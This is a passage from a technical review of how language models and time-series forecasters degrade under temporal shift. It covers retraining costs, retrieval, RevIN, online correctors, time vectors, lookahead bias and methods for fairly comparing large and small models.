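After standard pretraining on shuffled data, the largest model needed 34% more steps than the smallest to replace a fact. Each step also takes about six times as much compute, so the whole update takes about eight times as much. Zhao and Zhu explain the number of steps as the initial gap in log-probability between the old and new answers, divided by the speed at which training closes it. If a model gives the old employer a probability of 90% and the new one 1%, the gap is 4.5. If it gives the new one only 0.01%, the gap is 9.1, which takes twice as many steps to close at the same speed. Larger models tended to be more confident in the old answer.

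Training in date order removed this disadvantage of size, and the largest model then needed the fewest steps for new people, mostly because its larger initial gradient closed the gap faster. But the larger models also learned about more people, so size wasn't the only difference between the models. The number of steps needed on one repeated sentence also doesn't show how many different examples a model needs to learn a new pattern.

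Date order had a similar effect on a published model. Zhao and Zhu continued training Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a mixture of shuffled older records and recent records in date order. Learning later changes took 1.8 times as many steps when all the same records had been shuffled.

Cost also determines how often a model should be updated. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of retraining to the cost of errors and look for the schedule with the lowest total. They argue that drift detectors retrain far too often when retraining is expensive, because the detectors ignore its cost. Suppose a model makes a million predictions a month, each error costs $1, and the error rate rises by half a percentage point for every month since the last update. Retraining every k months then costs, per month,

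$$\frac{c}{k} + 5{,}000 \times \frac{k-1}{2}$$

where c is the cost of one retraining. The total is lowest at k = √(c/2,500). A small model that costs $10,000 to retrain should be retrained every 2 months, and retraining and ageing together cost $7,500 a month. A large one that costs $250,000 should be retrained every 10 months, for a total of $47,500. To be worth using, the large model has to be 4 percentage points more accurate when both are new, even though both age at the same rate. That margin shrinks if many tasks share the same updated model, or if changing a few weights is enough.

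## Adapting to change without further training

Most users of a commercial model can't retrain it, and retraining costs more as models get larger. But users can put recent text in the prompt, rescale the inputs or correct the outputs. With an open model, they can also combine the weights of versions fine-tuned on data from different years.

### Retrieved news articles

Models' accuracy on Daily Oracle's forecasting questions fell from year to year when they had no outside information. Dai and colleagues tested whether retrieval helped, using an archive of about 1.25 million news articles from 2019 to 2024. A search formula called BM25 ranked articles by the words they shared with each question, giving rare words more weight. The prompt included the top five articles, cut to 512 words each. The search covered only articles published before the day the answer became known, and in some tests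 the archive also stopped at a fixed earlier date.

Mixtral's accuracy on true-or-false questions improved as the archive of articles became more recent, and dropped for questions dated just after the archive ended. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, whose training data run to March 2023, sometimes did worse with an archive that ended before that date than with no articles. Archives ending in September 2023 or March 2024 helped it considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with retrieval than without it, perhaps because it had already learned a lot about the events in training and irrelevant articles led it to wrong answers.

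Accuracy still declined over the years with every archive. Part of Mixtral's improvement also came from refusing fewer questions, as its refusal rate fell from 14–28% to 3–15%. For example, a model that refuses 20% of true-or-false questions and gets 55% of the others right scores 44%. If retrieval halves the refusals but makes the answers no more accurate, the score rises to 49.5%. The decline over the years remained when Dai and colleagues left out refusals.

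Most models scored close to 90% when the prompt included the article each question was based on. Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to outdated internal representations and conclude that models need continued pretraining, but harder questions could also explain the decline.

### The second mention of a new word

Recent text in the context can help a model predict words that hardly appeared in its training data. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this on their 287 newly frequent words, such as "Novichok". At a word's first mention in an article, the old model's perplexity was about 695, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.14%. At the second mention, when the model still had the first in memory and could copy the word from it, perplexity was about 76, or 1.3%.

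If the first mention had dropped out of memory, perplexity at the second was about 2,719. This is higher than at the first mention, and loss of memory can't be the only reason. The memory held 1,600 tokens and the average article had 551 words, so the first mention dropped out only in unusually long articles where the word went unused for a long stretch. Such words were probably harder to predict anyway.

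Updating the weights after each document lowered the figure from 76 to 44, so copying from context and gradient updates work well together. Copying can't help with a word's first mention, but a retrieved article that already uses the word might.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

News articles can supply new facts, but under concept drift a classifier needs recent labels. Labelled examples in the prompt can provide these. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) tried this with a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using only examples dated before the prediction, and found that they didn't help. The paper's explanation is that small models use examples mainly to recognise the task, which this model had already learned through fine-tuning.

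The examples had to be older than the prediction but did not have to be close to it in time, and each task used the same examples throughout, so this was not really a test of recency. For yes-or-no tasks, the prompts also balanced positive and negative examples, which would hide a change in how common each answer is.

A direct test would give a larger model the same number of examples from either the latest period or an earlier one, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

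### Rescaling a series whose level has shifted

Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, lets a forecaster handle a series that has moved to a new level. It rescales each input window x by the window's own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reverses the step on the forecast:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma f(\tilde{x}) + \mu$$

Here f is the forecasting model. The original method learns an extra scale and offset, but *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) found that these make almost no difference.

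Suppose a model has learned that the sequence −1, 0, 1 continues with 2.

| Window | Mean | Standard deviation | Rescaled window | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 110 | 100 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 | 120 |
| 290, 300, 310 | 300 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 | 320 |
| 280, 300, 320 | 300 | 20 | −1, 0, 1 | 340 |

The same weights produce sensible forecasts at the old level, at the new level, and when the swings double in size. If the model instead normalized every window with the training period's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 10, the values in the second window would become 19, 20 and 21, far outside the range it was trained on.

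The method works less well while the window still contains data from before the shift. If a series jumps from 100 to 300, a window of 100, 100, 100, 300 has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 100. The rescaled values are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, so the model has to output 1.5 to forecast 300, while an output of 0 gives a forecast of 150. With a window of 512 steps, the old level can affect the mean for hundreds of steps after the shift.

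Berthelier and colleagues trained the same transformer with different scaling methods. For electricity customers in the training data, RevIN reduced the mean squared error on later dates by a factor of 2.6 to 4.8, compared with using one mean and standard deviation for the whole training set. RevIN also puts large and small customers on the same scale, so not all of this improvement comes from handling temporal shift. On new dates and new sites, RevIN reduced the error for solar power by 40% to 45% but increased it for road traffic by 12% to 18%. Traffic levels differed little between periods and sensors, so removing the level probably discarded useful information.

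RevIN can't correct concept drift. If 90, 100, 110 used to be followed by 120 and is now followed by 100, the rescaled window is the same as before, so the forecast is too. RevIN also can't correct a change in a distribution's shape, such as when a steady series starts to have rare spikes. *NoRIN* (2026) points out that every method of this kind only moves and stretches the distribution.

In other cases an accurate forecast depends on the level that rescaling discards. If a machine can produce at most 310 units, the model should not forecast 320 from the second window in the table, but the rescaled data no longer show that the machine is at its limit. Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example.

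Outliers are also a problem, because one extreme value shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. *NoRIN* mentions an analysis that replaces these two statistics with more robust ones, such as the median. In the window 100, 100, 100, 300, the median is still 100. The median is better than the mean here if 300 was a recording error, but worse if 300 is the new level.

Small models can also use RevIN. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which a simple linear model with RevIN beat most deep networks on standard datasets. A large forecaster's ability to follow a new level may therefore come more from rescaling its inputs than from its size.

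### A small online model beside a fixed forecaster

A small model that learns from new data can also be used alongside a large one. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025) describes ELF, a method that combines a pretrained forecaster, whose weights never change, with a linear model that is refit every 200 time steps.

The linear model predicts the next values from the last 520. ELF first converts the series into waves of different frequencies and drops the fastest ones, which leaves fewer coefficients to fit. It then updates an exact least-squares solution with the new data, without starting the calculation again. The final forecast is a weighted average of the two models' forecasts. If A and B are the total past losses of the pretrained and linear models, the pretrained model's weight is

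$$w = \frac{e^{-\eta A}}{e^{-\eta A} + e^{-\eta B}}$$

where η controls how strongly the weight responds to losses. With η = 1, if the linear model's loss has been 0.2 lower in each of five updates, A − B = 1 and the pretrained model's weight is 27%.

A weight based on the whole history reacts slowly. Suppose the pretrained model's loss was 0.1 lower in each of 100 updates, and after a shift the linear model's is 0.2 lower. Their total losses become equal after 50 more updates. A weight based on only the last five updates favours the linear model after two updates. ELF calculates both kinds of weight and mixes them according to which has worked better.

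Lee and colleagues tested ELF with five pretrained forecasters on up to nine datasets and three forecast lengths. ELF reduced the error in all 129 combinations. The average reduction ranged from about 4% for TTM, a small pretrained model from IBM, to about 13% for the small version of Salesforce's Moirai. Each update took 0.38 seconds on two ordinary processors, which was 2,506 times faster than fine-tuning TTM online. ELF's forecasts were also 5.89% better on the four datasets in that comparison.

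These gains don't measure how far the pretrained models were out of date, because the linear model also learns patterns specific to one series, which a general forecaster may never have learned. The linear model is fitted to all the data so far, not just the latest, so quick reactions to a shift come mostly from the weights. Comparing ELF with a linear model fitted once and never updated would show how much the continued updates add.

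*Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different corrector, ORCA, on newer forecasters, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. ORCA predicts the large model's error from the recent data and the model's own forecast, then uses weights like ELF's to set how much of the correction to apply. Across eight datasets and five forecasters, it reduced mean squared error by 6.3% on average, equivalent to about 3% in root mean squared error. Mean squared error fell in 36 of the 40 cases, and the changes ranged from a 21.2% decrease to a 3.3% increase.

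Simpler correctors can make forecasts much worse. On six of these datasets, exponential smoothing of past errors raised the mean squared error by 126% on average. Ridge regression with the same inputs as ORCA reduced the error by 2% to 6% on four datasets of electricity transformer readings, but raised it by 114% on exchange rates and 314% on weather. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the trade-off between making a corrector flexible enough to follow real changes and keeping it from fitting noise.

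ORCA added 35 to 62 milliseconds per step to the 121 to 387 that the large models took on a high-end Nvidia chip. It also paused for two to three and a half seconds every 96 steps to train. Its developers have not yet tested it on data with abrupt structural breaks. Breaks should be difficult for it, because it learns from a forecast only after the actual values for all the predicted steps have arrived, which takes 336 steps for the longest forecasts.

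Correctors like these suit forecasting because the true values become known as time passes. *COSA*, which also adds a small corrector to a fixed forecaster, contrasts this with image recognition, where the right answers usually don't become available soon after the predictions.

### Time vectors

Nylund and colleagues adapt a model by doing arithmetic on its weights. They fine-tune the same pretrained T5 model separately on each year's data, then subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones:

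$$\tau_{\text{year}} = \theta_{\text{year}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

A time vector, τ, is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on data from one period and its pretrained weights. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model, 0.53 after fine-tuning on data from 2015 and 0.59 after fine-tuning on data from 2020. The two time vectors are 0.03 and 0.09 at that weight. Their average is 0.06, so the weight is 0.56 in the model for a year in between. Repeating this calculation for every weight produces a complete model without any data from that year.

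The table shows average results for a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on the years between the first and last. Summary scores measure overlap with a reference summary.

| Model | Perplexity on news | News summaries | Party of a politician's tweet, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the first year | 13.92 | 38.6 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the last year | 13.84 | 35.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of the two vectors | 13.77 | 38.9 | 77.7 |
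| Best mixture for each year | 13.75 | 40.1 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the test year | 13.65 | 42.4 | 83.4 |

On the party task, a plain average of the two old models closed 58% of the gap between the better one and a model fine-tuned on the target year. It closed 37% on news perplexity but only 8% on summaries. The results for the best mixtures are somewhat optimistic, because Nylund and colleagues chose those mixtures by their scores on the target years.

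Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with time, since the average draws on two years of training data and each single model on only one. A model fine-tuned on both years would be a useful control. But on news perplexity, the best mixture gave more weight to the first model for an early year and to the last model for a late year, so the models' weights seem to contain information about time.

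Predicting a future year is harder, because there is no later model to interpolate towards. Nylund and colleagues take a task model from an old year and add the difference between two language models, one fine-tuned on unlabelled text from the target year and the other on unlabelled text from the old year:

$$\tau_{\text{new task}} \approx \alpha_1 \tau_{\text{old task}} + \alpha_2 \tau_{\text{new text}} - \alpha_3 \tau_{\text{old text}}$$

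This method doesn't need new labels, but it still requires training on text from the new period, so it can't prepare a model for a year that hasn't happened yet. It also requires choosing three coefficients. Nylund and colleagues tried 324 combinations for each target year and reported the best one, which can't be identified without labels from that year.

Even with this advantage, the results were mixed. Starting from a party classifier for 2015, the method didn't help the smallest T5. It made the middle-sized model worse on 2016 and 2017 but better on 2019 and 2020. The largest models generally gained more. On many tasks, multiplying the old task vector by a constant also improved scores on later years, although this adds no information about the new period.

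Averaging the vectors from every year doesn't produce a good general model either. On the party task, the smallest T5 had an average F1 score of 60.8 with this method, compared with 71.0 for the best single-year model and 78.5 for one trained on all years together.

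## How to compare large and small models fairly

If a small model predicts better than a large one, the reason could be size, pretraining, dynamics or newer data. To find out which, researchers have to change one of these at a time. Someone who only wants to choose between two complete systems needs a different design.

### Separating size from pretraining and dynamics

A model can be large or small, pretrained or not, and dynamic or static, which gives eight combinations. The table gives invented numbers for how many points of accuracy each model loses in the year after training.

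| Pretrained | Dynamic | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 8 | 9 |
| no | yes | 3 | 4 |
| yes | no | 6 | 6 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 2 |

Only a comparison within a row isolates the effect of size. Here, being large costs one point without pretraining and nothing with it.

Many published comparisons use models that differ in several properties at once. A small dynamic model without pretraining loses 3 points, and a large static pretrained one loses 6. Changing one property at a time shows where the extra 3 points come from. Pretraining the small model lowers its loss from 3 to 2, making it larger has no effect, and then removing the dynamics raises the loss from 2 to 6. The large model loses more only because it is static. The Reddit study could not make this check because it had neither a small pretrained transformer nor a BERT with dynamic topics.

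A study that can't run all eight models needs at least one complete row, although the effect of size in one row may not hold in another. Holzinger and Colletti's model families differ in capacity, and they propose using capacity-matched pairs in future work.

### Matching parameters, compute or running cost

Models of different sizes may also differ in how much text they train on. Suppose a model with 400 million parameters trains on 80 billion tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters needs ten times the compute to train on the same text. With equal compute, it gets only 8 billion tokens, or 2 per parameter compared with the smaller model's 200, and would probably be badly undertrained. Researchers can match the text to measure what extra parameters add, or match the compute to learn how best to use a fixed amount of it.

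Models with similar parameter counts can also differ greatly in training compute. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained ChronoBERT, with 149 million parameters, on 460 billion tokens, and ChronoGPT, with 124 million, on 21 billion. ChronoBERT therefore used about 26 times as much training compute. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, ChronoBERT scored 84.7 and ChronoGPT scored 75.4. He, Lv and colleagues attribute the gap to ChronoGPT's design, which processes text only from left to right, but ChronoBERT's extra training may also have helped.

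The gap in compute can be much smaller between two series of models than between single models from each. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, one per year, each with 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens. Kelly and colleagues took the yearly versions of their 4-billion-parameter model from a single run on a trillion tokens. Their latest version has three times as many parameters as each of Yan and colleagues' models and used about 30 times as much compute, but their whole series used only about 2.5 times as much as all twelve smaller models combined.

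Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, making 120 million 500-token predictions takes as much compute as training did. If a model will be used heavily, training a smaller one for longer can therefore be worthwhile. Retrieved articles and long histories also add tokens to every prediction.

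Parameter count alone is little guide to a model's accuracy. In Goktas and colleagues' tests on single series, the original Chronos won 62.6% of its comparisons at 20 million parameters, 56.1% at 200 million and 62.6% at 710 million. The counts also need checking, because the same study lists TiRex at 300 million parameters and TS-Arena lists it at 35 million.

### Equal data, updates and tuning

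Both models should have data up to the same date, whether the data reach them through training, a stored state, the prompt or retrieved documents. Suppose a large model trained on data up to December 2019 is tested on data from 2021 against a small model that takes in each week's posts. By the end of the test, the small model has had two more years of data, so any lead it has may have nothing to do with size.

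Both models should receive the same data at the same time. If labels arrive 30 days late in real use, both models should receive them 30 days late in the comparison. If a pretrained forecaster receives last week's sales, the fitted model it is compared with should receive them too. Updates should follow the same schedule or use the same total compute, and the choice between these can change which model performs better.

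Unequal tuning can also decide a close comparison. Suppose the true scores of different settings vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the validation data reliably identify the best setting tried. The best of 4 random settings is then about 2.1 points above average, and the best of 16 is about 3.5 points above it, so a model tuned with 16 trials gains an advantage of about 1.5 points over one tuned with 4. Giving both models the same number of trials removes this advantage but requires more compute for the large model. Giving them equal tuning budgets is also defensible, as long as the study reports which rule it used.

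Validation data should be more recent than the data used for fitting, because randomly chosen validation examples favour settings that suit the old period, such as a very long training window. Goktas and colleagues slide a window along each series and divide it, in date order, into context, training and validation parts. They fit every combination of settings on the earlier parts and test it on the validation part, then move the window forward by the length of that part. They use the settings with the lowest validation error in the final test. Refitting the chosen model on all data up to the test date includes the newest examples, which Cai and Ye found to matter on business tables.

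### Choosing a model from old and recent results

Recent validation data are the most relevant, but there may be few of them. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose a method for deciding how far back to look when comparing two models. For each window of the k latest periods, they average the difference between the models' losses, Δ, and calculate an allowance for noise, ψ. They then estimate the bias from using old data:

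$$\hat{\varphi}_k = \max_{i \le k}\left(|\hat{\Delta}_k - \hat{\Delta}_i| - \hat{\psi}_k - \hat{\psi}_i\right)_+$$

The plus sign turns negative values into zero. A long window therefore counts as biased only if it disagrees with a shorter one by more than noise could explain. The method picks the window with the smallest sum of noise and bias. In this invented example, the difference is model A's error minus model B's, in points.

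| Window | Difference | Noise | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 36 months | −2.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The method uses 12 months and chooses model B. The full 36 months would have favoured model A, which was better in the past.

Estimating the difference between two models' errors directly often allows a longer window of data than estimating each error separately, because changes that affect both models equally cancel out. To choose among more than two models, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons for eight models.

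The method provably chooses a window that is nearly as good as the best one under its error bound, without needing the data's rate of change as an input. The proof assumes bounded losses and independent examples. Forum posts about the same event are not independent, so the method's noise allowance would probably be too small for them.

### Models that have read about the test period

A time split does not make a comparison fair if the large model's pretraining text covers the test period. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define the problem by dividing an outcome into two parts:

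$$y = \mu(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here μ(x) is the best possible forecast from the information available at the time, and ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. If a model's forecasts correlate with ε, the model must be using later information.

In one test, Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, was given the opening of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019. It was asked for each company's risks in 2020 and told to consider only information up to the call. Even so, 6.8% of the answers mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not exist when the calls took place. Without the instruction to consider only earlier information, 12.2% did.

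Their other test used 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. The model received the biographies of the two main candidates and had to name the likelier winner. It was right 70% to 80% of the time even in races with margins of 2% or less, which should be nearly unpredictable. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online political encyclopedia whose editors update pages after elections, so some of them may have revealed the winner, a weakness the COVID-19 test doesn't have.

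Both tests can prove leakage but can't rule it out. Hiding names doesn't reliably prevent leakage. GPT-4 identified the company in 70% of earnings calls after Sarkar and Vafa removed its name, and in 61% after they also removed its products.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure what a model remembers about a particular day. They give Llama 3.3 only a company's name and ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell, with "unknown" as a third option. They measure recall as the combined probability of "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the share price soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Average recall fell to almost zero after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

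The model's forecasts from news headlines also predicted returns better where recall was high. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third. Leakage is a likely cause, but memorable days may also have more informative headlines. The pattern disappeared in 2024, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because recall was then so low everywhere that it varied little.

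Leakage can reverse the ranking of a large model and a simple rule. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) compares trading strategies in two periods. In the earlier period, which includes 2021, DeepSeek 3.2 earned an excess return of 20.7 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for a momentum rule, which follows recent price trends. In the later period, DeepSeek's excess return was about −1.0 and the rule's was 5.8. Someone who tested only on the earlier period would therefore have chosen the strategy that did worse in the later one, although two market periods are too few to rule out luck.

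Numerical forecasters have the same problem. According to Goktas and colleagues, all but one of the pretrained forecasters in the GIFT-Eval benchmark were trained on some of the benchmark's test data.

### Point-in-time models and what they cost

Sarkar and Vafa's remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before the test period. That text should also not be selected using later information, for example by keeping only news about companies that survived. He et al. built ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. As a check, they asked ChronoBERT to name the winners of presidential elections. No version named a new president before his first election. The 2020 version answered "Trump" for 2024, but he had already been president.

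Later training stages can also leak information from after the date limit. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) extends the limit to the examples that teach ChronoGPT to follow instructions. Yan and colleagues had a 2026 model write such examples from each year's web pages, but allowed it to use only words from the page and a fixed list of connecting words. Yan and colleagues, like He and colleagues, used text chosen by a quality filter from 2024, so a small source of leakage remains.

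Estimates of how much leakage helps depend on what else differs between the models. He and colleagues tested share trading based on news and concluded that leakage was modest, because ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80 and Llama 3.1 had 4.90. But Llama 3.1 is also more than 50 times larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of leakage from the effect of size.

Yan and colleagues compared models within the same family. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each year's headlines were scored by the previous year's version, and 3.65 when the 2024 version scored all of them. The same change raised the ratio for Kelly and colleagues' model from 3.37 to 3.52. Part of these gains may come from better training text in later years, but they are cleaner estimates than comparisons across families give.

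Point-in-time models are also less capable in general. Kelly and colleagues describe the sacrifice as "very little", but their 4-billion-parameter model averages 58.1% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 69.2% for Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 58.5% for a Gemma with 1 billion parameters. The gap between the two 4-billion-parameter models is small for completing descriptions of everyday scenes (72.2% against 76.0%) but large for easy science questions (54.4% against 81.8%).

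The date limit explains little of this gap. The tested version includes text up to the end of 2024, yet it also trails LLaMA-7B, which dates from early 2023 and averages 66.1%. In Yan and colleagues' series, where the training recipe stays the same, the instruction-tuned 2013 version averages 39.4 on general tests and the 2024 version 41.8. The amount and choice of training text are more likely causes. In practice, date-limited models do worse mainly because they are built on academic budgets.

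When large and small models are compared on past data, an ordinary large model may have been trained on the answers. A point-in-time model, trained only on data from before the test period, rules this out, but its results may underestimate what large models can do. Testing ordinary models only on data from after their release avoids both problems but leaves a short test period.

### Measuring accuracy and decay together

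Decay needs to appear beside the future score. Dividing by the advantage over chance, as in the recalculation of the yearbook results, is one way to correct for a model's starting accuracy. Effective robustness is another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines it as the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's original accuracy predicts:

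$$\rho(f) = \text{shifted score}(f) - \beta(\text{original score}(f))$$

The function β comes from a line fitted to the scores of many ordinary models. The fit usually uses the logit of each score, log(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie close to a straight line. For a set of shifts in photographs, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. A model with 75% accuracy has a logit of 1.10, so its predicted logit on the shifted photographs is 0.76 × 1.10 − 1.49 = −0.65, which corresponds to 34% accuracy. The table applies this line to two invented models.

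| Model | Original accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 34% | 45% | +11 |
| B | 85% | 46% | 50% | +4 |

Model A is more robust relative to its starting accuracy, but model B is still the better choice for the shifted data. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) makes the same distinction and recommends looking for both qualities.

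To apply effective robustness to temporal shift, a study would fit a new line to ordinary models with the same training cutoff and the same later test period. If small and large models fall on one line, the large models differ only in being more accurate, and that accuracy predicts the size of their drop. In image recognition, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that randomly removing training data lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness.

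A linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data does not always exist. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy labels and irrelevant features can make models with higher original accuracy do worse on shifted data. Models trained on different data are also hard to compare, because a test set that resembles one model's training data may not resemble another's. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore uses several original test sets. Comparing a web-trained encoder with a network trained only on one forum would require the same approach.

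Iovine and colleagues propose dividing an old model's accuracy by that of a newly trained one, which can also change how serious a drop looks. Around 1970, one method's accuracy on the yearbook portraits dropped from about 99% to 77%, but this was still about 90% of what new models achieved. The researchers also count how many years a model keeps a chosen share of the attainable accuracy. On satellite images, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning stayed above a 60% threshold for 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.9 for a method based on contrastive learning, although their original accuracies were almost equal. Each method is compared with its own retrained accuracy, so one that learns little from any period can still get a high ratio. The ratio therefore needs to be reported alongside the score on future data.

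Percentage drops in R-squared are especially misleading. Suppose two models have squared errors of 30 and 60 in both years, while the variance of the true values falls from 100 to 50. The first model's R-squared falls from 0.70 to 0.40, a drop of 43%. The second model's R-squared falls from 0.40 to −0.20, a drop of 150%. Neither model's errors have grown, and the second model only seems more fragile because its R-squared started closer to zero. Reporting squared errors alongside R-squared would prevent this mistake.

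### Uncertainty across time

A test on 10,000 posts contains less information than the number suggests, because posts from the same week share events and moods. If each week has m posts and the errors on two posts from the same week have correlation r, the equivalent number of independent posts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With 500 posts a week and a correlation of only 0.02 between results from the same week, 10,000 posts give about as much information as 910 independent ones. For a model with 80% accuracy, this raises the standard error of the accuracy from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Yan and colleagues account for correlation within each day by grouping headlines by date when they calculate standard errors.

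Neighbouring weeks can be related too, so a more general method resamples whole blocks of time. It divides the test period into blocks of, say, four weeks, draws blocks at random with replacement until the sample is as long as the original, and calculates the difference in the two models' performance on that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. Both models must use the same blocks in each repetition, so that a difficult month affects both. Twenty weeks contain only five four-week blocks, too few for a reliable interval.

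Resampling one test period can't show what would have happened in a different one. If the GameStop episode had started just after the training cutoff instead of before it, another model might have won. Repeating the whole comparison at several cutoffs, with both models retrained each time, shows whether the winner stays the same. Results from different cutoffs partly share training and test data, so six cutoffs provide less evidence than six independent trials. Results also vary between random starts, and measuring that variation requires repeated training at the same cutoff.

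### When faster retraining outweighs accuracy

Suppose a large model has an error rate of 0.20 when new and its owner retrains it every year. A small model starts at 0.23 and gets monthly retraining. Both error rates rise by s per year and return to their starting values after each update. A model's average age is half the time between updates, so the average errors are

$$\text{large} = 0.20 + \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{small} = 0.23 + \frac{s}{24}$$

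| Yearly rise s | Large, retrained yearly | Small, retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.210 | 0.231 |
| 0.065 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.238 |

The small model has a lower average error when s is above about 0.065. Both models age at the same rate, so this is not evidence that small models age better. If the large model is also retrained monthly, its average error is always 0.03 lower than the small model's. If it is retrained quarterly, its average error is 0.20 + s/8, and the small model does better only if s is above 0.36.

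### Comparing whole systems at equal cost

Many practitioners would object that they deploy whole systems, not isolated properties. If retraining the large model costs twelve times as much as retraining the small one, the two schedules in the example cost the same per year. Retraining both models monthly would make the large one twelve times as expensive to keep up to date. For someone deciding what to deploy, the comparison at equal cost is the right one, even though it can't show why one model did better.

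The result of a comparison depends on the budget. Cheaper computing, a second task that shares the same large model, or a sharp rise in the number of predictions can change which model wins. The cost should therefore include tuning, labels, retraining and running the model. Holzinger and Colletti suggest combining their tests of decay with retraining under explicit compute budgets, which would measure how much compute each model needs to recover.

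| Question | What to hold equal | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Does size affect decay? | Training data, pretraining, dynamics, updates, tuning | Number of parameters |
| Does pretraining reduce decay? | Architecture, size, labels, updates, tuning | Pretraining |
| Does tracking change help? | Size, pretraining, access to recent data, tuning | A moving state or regular updates |
| Which system should someone deploy? | Total cost, test period, delay of labels | Everything else |

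### Checklist

- Decide whether the question is about one property or about whole systems.
- Give every model the same latest date of data and the same delay for labels.
- Match either the update schedule or the total cost, and report which.
- Report parameters, training tokens and running cost.
- Give each model the same tuning effort, and choose settings on data from after the fitting period.
- Use pretrained models from before the test period.
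- Report the in-distribution score, future score and decay together.
- Test several cutoffs, and resample the difference between models in blocks of time.
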